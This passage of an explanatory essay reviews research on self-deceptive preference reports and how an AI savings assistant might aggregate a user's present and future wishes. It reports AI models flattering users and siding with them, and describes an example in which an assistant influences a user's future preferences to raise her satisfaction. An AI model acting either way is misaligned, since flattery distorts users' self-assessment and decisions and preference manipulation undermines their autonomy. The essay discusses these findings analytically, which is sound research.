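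Now suppose the feeling is worth 60 euros. If Bob is asked to give up 180 euros, he refuses, because he would lose 130, which is more than the feeling is worth. But on the list he can claim that he would donate at any price. The computer draws a price above 50 euros three times in four, and he then loses 75 euros on average, so the claim has an expected cost of 56.25 euros, which is less than the feeling is worth. Grand claims have a low expected cost on a list because the price drawn is usually well below the highest price claimed.

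The model therefore predicts that a single question will produce more generous answers than a list when people care a little about their image, and less generous answers when they care a lot. To test this, Bénabou and colleagues offered 697 participants in Bonn a choice between money for themselves and a 350-euro donation for treating tuberculosis in India, enough to save one life on average. Some chose between the donation and 100 euros. Others filled in a list of choices between the donation and amounts from 0 to 200 euros. In the private condition, not even the experimenters could connect a choice with a name. In the public condition, participants knew they would have to read their choice aloud to a committee of three.

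| Chose the donation over 100 euros | Single question | Price list |
|---|---|---|
| In private | 58.8% | 48.3% |
| In front of a committee | 62.5% | 71.9% |

The ranking reversed, as the model predicted. Neither difference between the formats is quite significant by the usual standard (p = 0.065 and 0.070), but the statistical evidence is stronger that an audience affected answers to the list more than it affected answers to the single question. When 366 other people chose between money and a voucher for the university's shop, the format made no significant difference.

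So neither format gets more honest answers in general. If these results carry over to savings, and Ana treats the assistant like a private notebook, she should flatter herself less when she fills in a table of options. But if she feels judged by the assistant, the table could make her answers less honest.

Who names the number also matters. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment by Gneezy and colleagues in which more customers bought a product when the seller offered it at a discount than when they could pay whatever they liked. Paying a low price that the seller has set is no evidence that the buyer is stingy. Similarly, Ana might find it easier to accept a suggested 10 percent than to propose it herself, although the suggestion could also move her answer toward the assistant's number.

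The words on a button can affect whether people click it. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel asked German university students to click anonymously on one of two statements. Clicking "I support the destruction of the environment" would send 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer, and clicking a statement in favor of protecting the environment would do nothing. The students understood that the click had no other effect, yet 40 percent refused to click the first statement. Some may have been protecting their self-image, and others may dislike saying something false. Under either explanation, Ana could react differently to a button labeled "Stop saving for my future" and one labeled "Keep 300 euros in my current account", even if both did the same thing.

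### Impressing others and impressing oneself

Survey researchers call people's tendency to give answers they think others approve of *social desirability bias*. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) measures it by comparing what individuals said with records of what they did. People who had done something discreditable denied it far more often than innocent people confessed to it. For creditable acts, such as voting, false claims were more common than false denials. Random mistakes would not consistently favor the socially approved answer.

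The size of the bias depends on the subject. In a survey of businesses in Uganda, 85 percent of those that had evaded tax denied it. Self-reported rates of social security fraud and cheating can be less than half the true rates. By contrast, people's reports of whether they finished a university degree contain only small errors, and Norwegians' answers about whether they voted match the electoral register 96 percent of the time. No register records what people want, so these figures can't show how far Ana's 20 percent is from what she wants.

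According to Bursztyn and colleagues, people may give such answers because they fear a penalty, worry about what others will think, or find the truth uncomfortable to admit even to themselves. A Norwegian experiment gives a rough idea of how much worry about others' opinions matters. After a local election in 2019, researchers surveyed some people by telephone and others through a web form. On the phone, 4.2 percent falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8 percent on the web. Only 0.3 percent in either group wrongly said they had not voted. Removing the human interviewer thus reduced false claims of voting by about a third. The rest could come from self-image, faulty memory, or doubts about the form's privacy.

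In principle, researchers could isolate the effect of self-image by hiding each answer from everyone except the person who gives it, which a *list experiment* tries to do. One group says how many of three harmless statements are true of them, and another group gets the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used illegal drugs." If the average count is 1.8 in the first group and 2.3 in the second, about half the people have used drugs, but the researchers can't tell which ones. As Bursztyn and colleagues point out, respondents still know their own answers, so this method cannot remove a bias that comes from self-image.

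Any bias left in a list experiment isn't a clean measure of self-image, because the method confuses people. When researchers used it with the Ugandan businesses, about 18 percent of those that appeared to admit evading tax had not evaded it, compared with 5 percent when the question was direct.

Most of this evidence is about past acts. *Image Motives Drive Lying Behavior Independent of Financial Incentives* (Barron, Kajackaite and Saccardo, 2025) is closer to Ana's case because it concerns tastes. In an online survey, 1,250 Americans answered 30 questions about their preferences, such as ice cream or cake, and hot or warm showers. For each question, one answer earned 5 points and the other none. Participants could see the points, which had no monetary value, before choosing.

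Democrats who first read that Republicans typically scored high averaged 96.3 points, compared with 102.1 for Democrats who had read nothing about either party. Reading that Democrats scored high did not significantly raise their scores, so they seem to have been trying to avoid resembling Republicans more than to resemble other Democrats. Republicans' scores did not change significantly, but the difference between the two parties' reactions wasn't significant either.

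Barron and colleagues describe these answers as lies. Some may have been, but a Democrat who had just read about Republicans could also have decided on the spot that she really did like cake better. Few people have firm views on such things, and Bem expected people without firm views to infer their preferences from their behavior. The scores don't distinguish these possibilities, but they do show that a remark about what sort of person gives an answer can change what people say they like.

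Self-image can also prevent lies. In another of their experiments, some people could earn £1.50 by saying they preferred phone calls to texting, and others by saying they preferred Donald Trump to Barack Obama. Barron and colleagues conclude that people stay truthful when a profitable lie would make them look bad, because they care about their image. For the same reason, Ana might not tell the assistant the strategic "0" that would get her the 10 percent she wants, because "0" is what an irresponsible person would say.

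### Believing it in order to be believed

Suppose the assistant will release some locked savings only if Ana convinces it that she will pay them back. She could pretend to be sure. According to Trivers's theory, she would do better to become sure, since she would then have no doubts to hide.

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested the theory on 288 people, who took an intelligence test in groups of four. The experimenters told half of the participants that they could earn 15 euros in a later face-to-face interview by convincing an "employer" that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half heard nothing about interviews at this stage. Everyone then privately estimated how likely they were to be in the top two. An accurate estimate gave them the best chance of winning a prize, and the instructions stressed that no other participant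 would see their estimate.

Those who expected to persuade someone put their chances at 62 percent on average, and the others at 58 percent. This difference loses statistical significance if one unusually pessimistic person is left out, but a follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference of about 6 points. The effect was stronger among people who thought confidence helps in such interviews. Schwardmann and van der Weele also looked for, but did not find, signs that people wanted to feel less guilty about lying, were thinking wishfully, or wanted to look consistent to the experimenter.

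To test whether confidence helps candidates, the researchers gave them a hint about their results that was wrong a quarter of the time. Candidates who received a better hint than they deserved became more confident, and employers rated them more highly. This held even among candidates who stated the same chance of success, so the employers must have been reacting partly to how the candidates behaved. However, the advantage did not appear with employers who had taken a short lesson in spotting lies, although Trivers's theory implies that sincere confidence should be most useful with them.

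This is a borderline case of non-strategic distortion. The candidates gave the inflated figure in private, where honesty was rewarded, so they were not misreporting strategically. But they would not have believed the figure without a listener to persuade. If Ana came to believe in her own reliability this way, questioning her sincerity would not reveal the error, but changing what she could gain by persuading the assistant might make it smaller.

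People can also persuade themselves of something because of another person. In a study by Gneezy and colleagues that Bénabou and Henkel review, participants advised clients on investments, one of which paid the adviser a commission but was worse for the client. Advisers recommended it more often if they learned of the commission before evaluating the investments than if they learned of it afterwards. They also chose it more often for themselves, which suggests that they had come to believe their own advice. This happened only when the risks were unclear enough to leave room for rationalization. Ana has similar room, because how she will feel later is very unclear.

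It is uncertain whether people deceive themselves to persuade a machine. Trivers's argument depends on faces and voices giving liars away. A typed message contains fewer such clues, so Ana may have less reason to deceive herself when she types to an assistant than when she speaks to one. She could still carry the habit over from dealing with people, as Wolff argues participants do in anonymous experiments.

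### What people tell AI systems

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) compared what people say they want from an AI assistant with what they choose. Fifty participants made 750 comparisons in total, each time choosing which of two imaginary emails they would rather have an AI draft. The emails differed in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender, and whether they were routine. Participants then ranked these four factors by how much each had mattered to them.

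They put urgency first, narrowly ahead of effort. In their choices, effort was the strongest factor and urgency had almost no effect overall. Lai and colleagues then tested how well simple rules could predict the choices:

| How the rule weighted the four factors | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| By the participants' stated priorities | 57.7% |
| Equally | 58.9% |
| By the participants' behavior | 61.3% |

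The rule based on behavior did significantly better than the one based on stated priorities, but the gap was small. Some advantage was to be expected, since Lai and colleagues derived the behavioral rule's weights from the same people's choices. A rule that always gave the more common answer would have been right 55.2 percent of the time, so stated priorities were of some use, but no more than weighting all four factors equally. The choices were also hypothetical, because nobody had a real email to send.

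Urgency came up in 20 percent of the reasons people gave while choosing and in 66 percent of their reflections afterwards. A close deadline may be a more respectable reason to want help than the hard work of writing, but people may also just name the reason that comes to mind most easily. The shift resembles memory errors that people make without any wish to look good. The study shows that people can misdescribe what they want from an assistant, but it did not test self-image and does not establish why they do so.

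In *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about a sensitive topic, and the results confirmed that people tend to reveal too much in such interviews. When participants could edit the transcript afterwards with help from an AI, they disclosed less identifying information. They all talked to a chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether they would have told a person less.

*Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot* (2025) reports three laboratory experiments with 26, 27 and 61 participants. Each person answered personal questions from a human, a humanoid robot and a smart speaker, on topics including student finances and work-life balance. The paper compares the themes and meaning of the answers, but to find out which listener got the most accurate ones, researchers would also need something to check them against, such as a bank record.

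People can be open with an assistant and still be wrong about themselves. Because Ana doesn't fear the assistant's contempt, she might tell it about a debt that she hides from her sister. Without that fear, she would have one less reason to answer falsely, but she could still mistakenly believe that she is a patient person who has had a bad year. An assistant that took her openness as a sign of self-knowledge would trust her description of herself too much.

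### Assistants that agree

A listener's reply can also change what people think of themselves. Cheng (2025) uses the term *social sycophancy* for an AI model's tendency to affirm users' actions, perspectives and self-image, not just their factual claims. If Ana says "20 percent" and the assistant praises her discipline, she gets good news about herself from both her own answer and the reply.

This tendency was common in the 11 AI models tested in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the published version of Cheng's study. The models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. When given Reddit posts about conflicts in which human readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. Newer models may behave differently.

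The researchers then ran experiments with more than 2,400 people. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, some participants imagined themselves in a conflict they read about, along with a reply from either a sycophantic model or one instructed to be critical but polite. Others discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat. A single exchange with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, it also made them more convinced that they were right, and they rated the sycophantic replies as better and more trustworthy.

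According to the researchers, the effect occurred because sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. When Ana decides how much to save, the other person is her later self, who can't join the conversation to object. An agreeable assistant that didn't mention her later self would make it easier for Ana to believe that her later self won't mind. The experiments covered only quarrels between people, so applying the finding to a conflict within one person is an extrapolation.

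Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured self-image more directly in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In Burro and Castagnetti's experiment, people seemed to discount flattery from someone they knew could profit by it. People who see no bias in a chatbot have no reason to discount its praise, so they are more likely to believe it.

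However, flattery doesn't always lead to more one-sided decisions. Human Progress reprints the abstract of an experiment in which 1,500 people received AI advice in 30 decision settings. The AI used flattering language and favored considerations that supported what users were already inclined to do, but on average its advice moved their choices away from their initial leanings. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had not expected this.

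These results are compatible because one set of experiments measured people's views of themselves and their conflicts, and the other measured their decisions. Even slanted advice can include a consideration the user had overlooked. An agreeable assistant could therefore raise Ana's opinion of her own patience and still talk her out of an extreme savings rate.

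## What distorted reports do to an assistant that weighs present and later wishes

Once Ana has answered, the assistant has to combine her answer with the wishes of her other selves before it moves any money. Researchers have mostly asked whose wishes should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget that and order her fast food. They compare eight objectives for such an assistant, such as satisfying the wishes she started with, has at each moment, or ends up with, and find flaws in all eight. Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats the problem as aggregating the attitudes of different selves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that aggregation requires deciding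 how much weight to give each self, and that a person is more than a collection of moments.

These proposals are about the wishes themselves. Ana's assistant has only reports of them, so it can save the wrong amount even with the right weights.

### A vote among Ana's selves

Suppose, with new invented numbers, that the earlier Ana wanted to save 15 percent of her pay, the present Ana wants to save 10, and the later Ana will want her to have saved 25. If the assistant averages the three, it saves 16.7 percent, and the present Ana can lower that to 13.3 by saying she wants to save nothing.

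Under a *strategy-proof* rule, no voter can get a result she likes better by lying about what she wants, whatever the other voters say. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a voting rule involves no chance, has at least three possible outcomes and allows voters to rank them in any order, it is strategy-proof only if one voter is a dictator.

The theorem does not apply if everyone's preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options lie along a line, each voter has one favorite, and she likes an option less the further it is from her favorite on either side. Preferences over savings rates are probably single-peaked, except for someone who wants to save either a lot or nothing.

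With single-peaked preferences, the assistant can make lying useless by choosing the median, the middle of the three reports. Here the median is 15. The present Ana would like less, but any answer from 0 to 15 leaves the median at 15, and a higher answer raises it. The later Ana would like more, but she could only lower it. The earlier Ana already has what she wants. Few other rules work as well. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin proved that if a rule uses only the voters' favorites, treats all voters alike and never picks an outcome when everyone would prefer another, it is strategy-proof only if it picks a median, sometimes after adding a few fixed votes.

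The median works for a single number, but a plan for lifetime spending is more complicated. Jackson and Yariv show that a decision maker who combines several "personalities" must be inconsistent over time unless one of them dictates the choice. Voting among the personalities can also produce a cycle, in which plan A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

### Which self gains

Suppose the present Ana still wants to save 10 percent but thinks of herself as patient and sincerely says "30". The median rises to 25, which is further from what she wants. Suppose instead that she reports her own wish correctly but has persuaded herself that her later self will want only 12 percent. If the assistant believes her, the median falls to 12, which is closer to what she wants now.

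| Reports for the earlier, present and later selves | Median | Points from the present self's wish | Points from the later self's wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: 15, 10, 25 | 15% | 5 | 10 |
| Flattering: 15, 30, 25 | 25% | 15 | 0 |
| Excusing: 15, 10, 12 | 12% | 2 | 13 |
| Flattering and excusing: 15, 30, 12 | 15% | 5 | 10 |

So the flattering report leaves Ana's present self with too little, and the excusing report does the same to her later self. If she makes both errors, they cancel out, and the assistant saves the same 15 percent it would have saved with accurate reports. A reasonable plan is therefore no evidence that the reports behind it were accurate.

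Small distortions don't change the median. If Ana had said "14" for herself, or "18" for her later self, the assistant would still have saved 15 percent. An average would shift by a third of every error. The earlier self's vote is safe from distortion only because it is on file. If the assistant had to ask Ana for it, she might misremember it as closer to what she wants now.

Ana's later self gains from a flattering report only if she keeps to the plan. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines and offered half of them a savings account with fixed installments. Those who accepted chose their own savings goal and the penalty for missing payments. The offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, about three days' wages. But 55 percent of those who opened an account defaulted and paid a penalty of about a day's wage. More than half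 of the defaults came right after opening, so few of the defaulters had built up savings to set against the penalty. Many of them ended up worse off under a plan they had chosen for their later selves.

John argues that the clients underestimated their self-control problems and chose penalties too small to keep them saving. He did not test whether they were also trying to think well of themselves. Some people may also sign up for commitments without much thought. Carrera and colleagues found that about half of those who took a contract to go to the gym more often also took one to go less often.

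One could object that Ana's "30" isn't a distortion. She may want to save 10 percent but wish she wanted to save 30. Philosophers call this wish a *second-order preference*, a preference about which preferences to have. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommender systems can't infer such preferences from behavior, since someone who clicks on celebrity gossip may wish she were less drawn to it. A recommender that respected these wishes would almost certainly have to ask users about them.

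If Ana has such a wish, the 25 percent plan serves her better than the table suggests. But she can wish she were more patient without wanting to live on three quarters of her pay in the meantime. She may also give a flattering answer when asked what sort of person she would like to be. Her clicks may exaggerate her impatience, but an assistant that relied on her answers instead might underestimate it.

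### What a rule against lying takes for granted

The median rule guarantees that Ana can't gain by lying. That guarantee still holds when she sincerely says "30", because she isn't lying and doesn't gain from her answer. But it is of little use to her unless she knows what she wants.

In *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, Budish and Kessler (2022) used a new system for allocating university courses to test the usual assumption that people know their wishes and can report them. Students reported their preferences accurately enough for the system to reduce envy, but their mistakes still did meaningful harm. They found it easier to say which of two courses they preferred than how strongly they preferred it. So a rule can be useful even when people report their wishes imperfectly. But students choosing courses have less reason to deceive themselves than Ana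 has when she describes her patience.

Some research on AI makes the same assumption. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses medians to limit what people can gain by misreporting their preferences when their feedback trains a model. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) allows for people who act against their own interests. In its model, an impulsive "system 1" decides how long to spend on content such as a video, and a fully rational "system 2" decides whether to start. The user can teach the algorithm what is good for her by turning down tempting content, but this works only if she looks far enough ahead. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes teaching the algorithm much easier.

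The signal works because system 2 knows the user's true interests. If Ana is unsure of hers, she might click "stop showing me shopping offers" because it makes her feel disciplined. The click would then be evidence of who she would like to be, and not necessarily of her true interests.

Strategy-proofness also assumes that people care only about the result. In *Report-dependent utility and strategy-proofness*, Meisner (2022) considers people who rank schools or other options and enjoy getting one they ranked highly. The model adds this pleasure to the value of the option, much as Bodner and Prelec add diagnostic utility to outcome utility. Meisner proves that even a tiny amount of this pleasure can make an untruthful ranking the best choice, depending on people's beliefs about their chances of admission.

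The median rule has a similar weakness. The present Ana gets 15 percent whether she says "0", "10" or "15", so even a slight pleasure in sounding patient is enough to make her say "15". Going from "25" to "50" also makes no difference to her savings, because the median can't rise above her later self's 25. If the assistant averaged the reports, each extra point she claimed would raise her savings by a third of a point. The median ignores many changes in what she says, so she can often flatter herself without having to save more. Saying "15" does no harm today, but the assistant stores it and may later count it as the true wish of an earlier self.

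Experiments give this idea some support. Kloosterman and Troyan (2023), in *Rankings-Dependent Preferences*, asked people how much they valued various household goods and then had them rank five. Under a strategy-proof rule, people took turns in random order, and each received their highest-ranked good that was still available. Those who got their first choice then valued it at $2.87 more than before, on average, while those who got their last choice valued it at $0.69 less. Only about 40 percent had ranked the goods truthfully. The evidence was weaker under another common rule, which is not strategy-proof.

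*The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures* (2021) reports that applicants to graduate psychology programs in Israel often said they would prefer not to receive funding, although it came with no strings attached and the procedure kept their answers private. Some may have misunderstood the procedure, and others may have wanted to avoid disappointment. Neither study tested whether people were trying to look good to themselves, but both show that people sometimes misreport what they want even when they gain nothing by it.

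### Speaking for a self who is absent

In the excusing case, the present Ana reported her own wish accurately, but the vote she cast for her later self was wrong. Strategy-proofness doesn't cover votes cast for someone else, and a person who fills in two of three ballots can set the median to any value she likes. If Ana came to believe that her later self would also want to save 10 percent, the median would be 10 whatever the earlier Ana wanted.

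The median rule works even when voters conspire, as long as each casts her own vote. To bring the median below 15 percent, someone who wants at least 15 would have to vote for less, and she would be worse off. The later Ana wants 25 percent and would never agree to vote for 12, so the excuse works only because she isn't there to cast her own vote.

Distorted reports can also undermine other ways of weighing the selves. An assistant could follow Ana's initial wishes, which would protect her later self from new excuses. But if she set it up while enthusiastic about a New Year's resolution, it would keep enforcing a flattering report. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that, under mild assumptions, someone who never departs from her plans must let her first-period preferences decide everything that follows.

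An assistant that tried to satisfy the later Ana would have to predict her wishes, and it could also influence them. In Carroll and colleagues' example, an assistant that has learned to maximize Alice's future satisfaction soothes her worries about her health, because this satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. If the present Ana says she won't mind having saved little, such an assistant would have a reason to agree and to influence her so that she later doesn't mind.

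The most cautious objective that Carroll and colleagues consider allows the assistant to act only if every self would be at least as satisfied as if the assistant did nothing. This gives the later Ana a veto. But if the assistant learns the later Ana's wishes from the present Ana, the present Ana can waive that veto by saying "I won't mind."

### Records, forecasts and other people's experience

The assistant could instead learn about Ana's later self from her records, from a forecast, or from people who are already old. Each of these sources can bring back part of the bias it was meant to avoid.

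Records can correct some mistakes about the future. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* imagines someone who wants apples today and wrongly believes she will want them tomorrow, when she will want oranges. The post argues for assessing people's preferences over time instead of at a single moment. By asking Ana every payday, an assistant could discover that her wishes change in ways she doesn't expect. But she could flatter or excuse herself each time she answers. If she says "20" out of vanity every January, ten years of records will contain the same error ten times.

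Records also don't show which of two conflicting answers to follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that when a person's moral judgment changes, the choice between the old and new judgments depends on why it changed. A later answer may deserve more weight if it reflects more thought, but not if the person paid less attention to the facts. Bank records don't rely on what Ana says, but they show what she did under past temptations, and she may have done some of it to feel patient. They also can't show what she will want at seventy.

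A forecast can repeat Ana's bias while appearing independent of her. Researchers build *digital twins*, language models that imitate a particular person based on that person's answers to interviews or surveys. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), one set of twins predicted people's survey answers 86 percent as well as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. Another set reached about 88 percent on a similar measure but reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects tested. The survey scores measure agreement with what people say, so if Ana always calls herself patient, a twin that does the same will count as accurate.

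The assistant might do better to ignore Ana's answers and predict her later wishes from facts such as her age and income. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) describes conflicting findings on how much accuracy this would sacrifice. In one study, extensive survey answers made digital twins no more accurate than demographic data alone, while in another, twins based on people's own accounts of themselves did better. Leaving out Ana's answers would keep her excuses out of the forecast, but the forecast would also miss anything unusual about her.

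Some systems let people talk to a simulation of their later self. *Future You* (2025) ages a user's photograph by 30 years and has a language model turn the user's life story into the older self's memories. The model is instructed to stay consistent with what the user wrote, so if Ana describes herself as patient, her simulated older self will probably remember being patient. *Letters from Future Self* (2025) instructs a model to present a "positive but realistic vision" of the user's future. These simulations may work well for their intended purposes, which are to help people feel connected to their future or explore careers. But if an assistant treated the simulation's answers as the later self's wishes, it would count the present self's report twice, because the simulation is built from that report.

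Other people's experience is the most independent of the three sources. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009) found that students predicted their enjoyment of a five-minute speed date more accurately when they knew only how another student had reacted than when they had information about the date itself. The same was true when they predicted their reactions to an evaluation by their peers. The students wrongly believed the information would help them more, so Ana might also resist being told that other people's experience is a better guide than her own imagination.

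But an older person's experience also reaches the assistant as a report. In the speed-dating experiment, according to Time, the report was a rating of enjoyment from 1 to 100. A student has little reason to deceive herself about a five-minute date, but a retired man who saved almost nothing has a strong reason to believe he doesn't mind. He may give the same rating whether he is content or making excuses. At least his answer doesn't depend on what Ana wants to buy this month, unless she chooses whom to ask. She could easily choose an uncle who never saved and says he has no regrets.

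## Detecting a report that its author believes

Ana says "20 percent" sincerely, so her assistant can't tell from her words or manner whether it is true and has to look for other evidence.

### Why sincere people don't look like liars

People who try to detect lies look for signs that the speaker knows the truth and is hiding it. According to *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), the mental effort of lying can make it hard to keep a story coherent when the stakes are high. Ana believes her own report, so she isn't making that effort. She will describe her patience the same way next week, and she may not hesitate, since the most biased students in the Korean-character experiment answered especially quickly.

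A language model that reads her messages may do no better. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* sorted the reasons a Mistral model gave when it misjudged whether texts were deceptive. When the model missed a deception, it commonly cited an honest tone, expressions of emotion or a consistent account. When it labeled a truthful text deceptive, it most often cited a misrepresentation of facts. Its reasons rarely addressed whether the author meant to deceive. Such a model might classify Ana's report as truthful because she sounds honest or, if it also had her bank record, as deceptive because her figures are wrong. Stronger models may reason better about intentions, but Ana could be honest and still be wrong about herself.

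*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studies motivated reasoning in language models by looking for signs of it in a model's internal activations before and after the model writes out its reasoning. An assistant can't examine Ana's mind this way. Studies of whether a model can recognize self-deception in its user seem to be rare, so nobody can say how often a model would be right.

### Paying for honest answers

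Experimenters often pay people for accurate answers, which is easy when there is a record to check. Nobody has a record of what Ana wants. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004), Prelec proposed a way to reward honesty when only the respondent knows the truth. People answer a multiple-choice question and also predict what share of the others will choose each answer. Each answer then earns the score

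ln (share of people who chose the answer / average share that people predicted for it)

The average is a geometric mean, and ln is the natural logarithm. The score is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

An invented example shows why honesty is rewarded. Suppose savers know that either 80 percent or 20 percent of them want to save 20 percent of their pay, that the rest want to save 10 percent, and that the two cases are equally likely. Ana really wants to save 20 percent. Because she is one of the savers, her wish is evidence about the others. By Bayes' rule, it makes the first case 80 percent likely, so she predicts that 68 percent will say "20". Someone who wants to save 10 percent predicts that only 32 percent will.

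If the first case is true and everyone is honest, 80 percent say "20", but the average prediction is only 58.5 percent because it includes the low predictions of people who want to save 10. The answer "20" scores ln(80/58.5), or 0.31, while "10" scores −0.62. In the second case the scores change places. Ana expects to score 0.13 on average if she says "20" and −0.43 if she says "10", so she does best by telling the truth. The argument assumes that the group is large, that the others answer honestly, and that people with the same opinion draw the same conclusions about the group.

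But the calculation depends only on what Ana believes she wants. If she wants to save 10 percent but believes she wants to save 20, she will make the same prediction and expect the same scores as if she did want to save 20, so the serum would reward her for giving the wrong answer.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method mainly by asking people whether they recognized things. People can usually tell when they are exaggerating what they recognize, so success with such questions wouldn't show that the method works when people are mistaken about their own wishes. MIT's *bayesian truth serum* lists applications to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. In those fields, many people can judge the same case and some know more than others, whereas only Ana can report her own wishes.

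Payment can still help people who could find the truth if they tried, as it did in Zimmermann's experiment. Bénabou and Henkel add that bad news also had more effect a month later if Zimmermann had told people in advance that he would pay them for accurate beliefs. But payment hardly helped the Kenyan parents who had more children than they had once wanted. Similarly, a reward can make Ana search her memory but can't give her self-knowledge she doesn't have.

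### Five tests for self-deception

The assistant could start by comparing a year of Ana's forecasts and memories with the true figures. Random errors should be too high about as often as too low, so if most of hers flatter her, she may have a motive. Bénabou and Henkel describe a study by Roy-Chowdhury in which schoolchildren remembered their math grades as better than they were, especially if they had done badly, and the errors grew with time. However, a child with the lowest possible grade can only misremember it as higher. Ana could also make one-sided errors without any motive, for example by forgetting every month that unexpected bills will come.

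The assistant would also have to decide in advance which errors count as flattering and which as excusing, because otherwise it could find a motive behind any error.

The assistant can rule out some other explanations by asking a matched question that has no bearing on Ana's self-image. Suppose Ana also manages her mother's bank account. The assistant could ask how often money went back out of savings in each account over the past year. If she is right about her mother's account and too optimistic about her own, carelessness with numbers is a poor explanation. In an experiment by Exley and Kessler that Bénabou and Henkel review, people made very few mistakes in simple addition when the mistakes could only benefit one charity over another, but many when the mistakes could benefit themselves at a charity's expense.

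It is hard to find two questions that differ only in what they reveal about Ana. She may know her mother's account better because she checks it more carefully. Saucet and Villeval came closer by asking people to remember how money had been divided. People remembered the fair option better when they had chosen it themselves, but not when a computer had chosen it.

The assistant can also ask the same question before and after a motive appears. On Monday, it asks Ana how many months last year she left her savings alone. On Friday, when she wants to take money out for a coat, it asks again. Last year hasn't changed, so if she now remembers more such months, wanting the coat may have affected her memory, as the M&M's seem to have done in May's experiment.

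In van der Weele and von Siemens's second experiment, people competed at push-ups. According to Bénabou and Henkel, the participants later changed their views on how much push-ups reveal about fitness, how much fitness matters to their self-image, and why they had entered. The changes were self-serving and depended on whether participants had learned that they did well or badly.

A change in Ana's answer could also be a lie to get the money. She might have remembered something in the meantime, or guessed what the assistant was testing. Experimenters sometimes prevent such guesses by changing the invitation and design of the second survey so that people don't connect it with the first. An assistant that did this would be hiding its purpose from the person it works for. The test also suits facts better than wishes, because seeing the coat may really have changed what Ana wants.

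The assistant can compare a user's reports with her logged behavior only if both cover the same thing over the same period. If her reports stay much more flattering than the record over time, that would suggest self-deception, especially if she explains away each entry when she sees it. But the record may be incomplete, for instance if she also keeps savings in cash. She may also have forgotten, misunderstood the question, or misdescribed herself for no self-serving reason, as Lai and colleagues' participants may have done.

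Finally, with Ana's permission, the assistant could ask her sister how much of this year's savings Ana will leave untouched, and ask Ana the same question. If Ana's forecast is much higher and her sister's turns out to be right, Ana probably overlooked something her sister could see. Both could also make forecasts about a third person, in case Ana is optimistic about everyone or her sister is pessimistic about everyone. The doctoral student's friend made this kind of forecast about her dissertation, and Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think it was fair, but one anecdote doesn't show that friends generally predict better.

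Ana's sister may also be jealous, see what Ana buys but not what she saves, or not know about a pay rise that Ana is expecting. And if they discuss the forecasts first, the sister may become too optimistic too. In an experiment by Oprea and Yuksel, people with similar test results were paired and could see each other's estimates of their own chances of having scored in the top half. The more pessimistic partner raised their estimate toward the other's, while the more optimistic partner hardly changed theirs.

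### Why behavior is an imperfect standard

Both Ana's statements and her transfers need checking, because people choose what they do, as well as what they say, partly for what it reveals about them. In a study by Henkel and Zimpelmann, people decided whether to invest in stocks after seeing how much some stockholders and non-stockholders had given to charity. The less the stockholders had given relative to the non-stockholders, the less likely people were to choose stocks. So if Ana holds no stocks, it may be because she dislikes the risk or the sort of person she thinks owns them.

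What people say about themselves can also change what they do next. Khan and Dhar found that people who had imagined volunteering rated themselves as more prosocial and were then more likely to choose designer goods over practical ones. Ana might likewise feel entitled to a treat after saying "20 percent". Her spending would then look like evidence against her statement, even though the statement had partly caused it.

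Behavior can also show weakness of will instead of what someone wants on reflection. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1 to her, exercising is worth −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards is worth 30. She discounts *hyperbolically*, so something t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. When she decides whether to join, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3, or 1, more than the 0 she gets by going home, so she joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2, or −1, so she goes home.

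Her behavior alone doesn't settle whether the wish to exercise or the wish to go home should count. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount this way, an observer generally can't learn enough about their preferences from their behavior to work out the best course of action for them. Ana's withdrawals could similarly mean that she doesn't want to save, or that she wants to but gives in when the money is within reach.

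### Five flattering errors in a row

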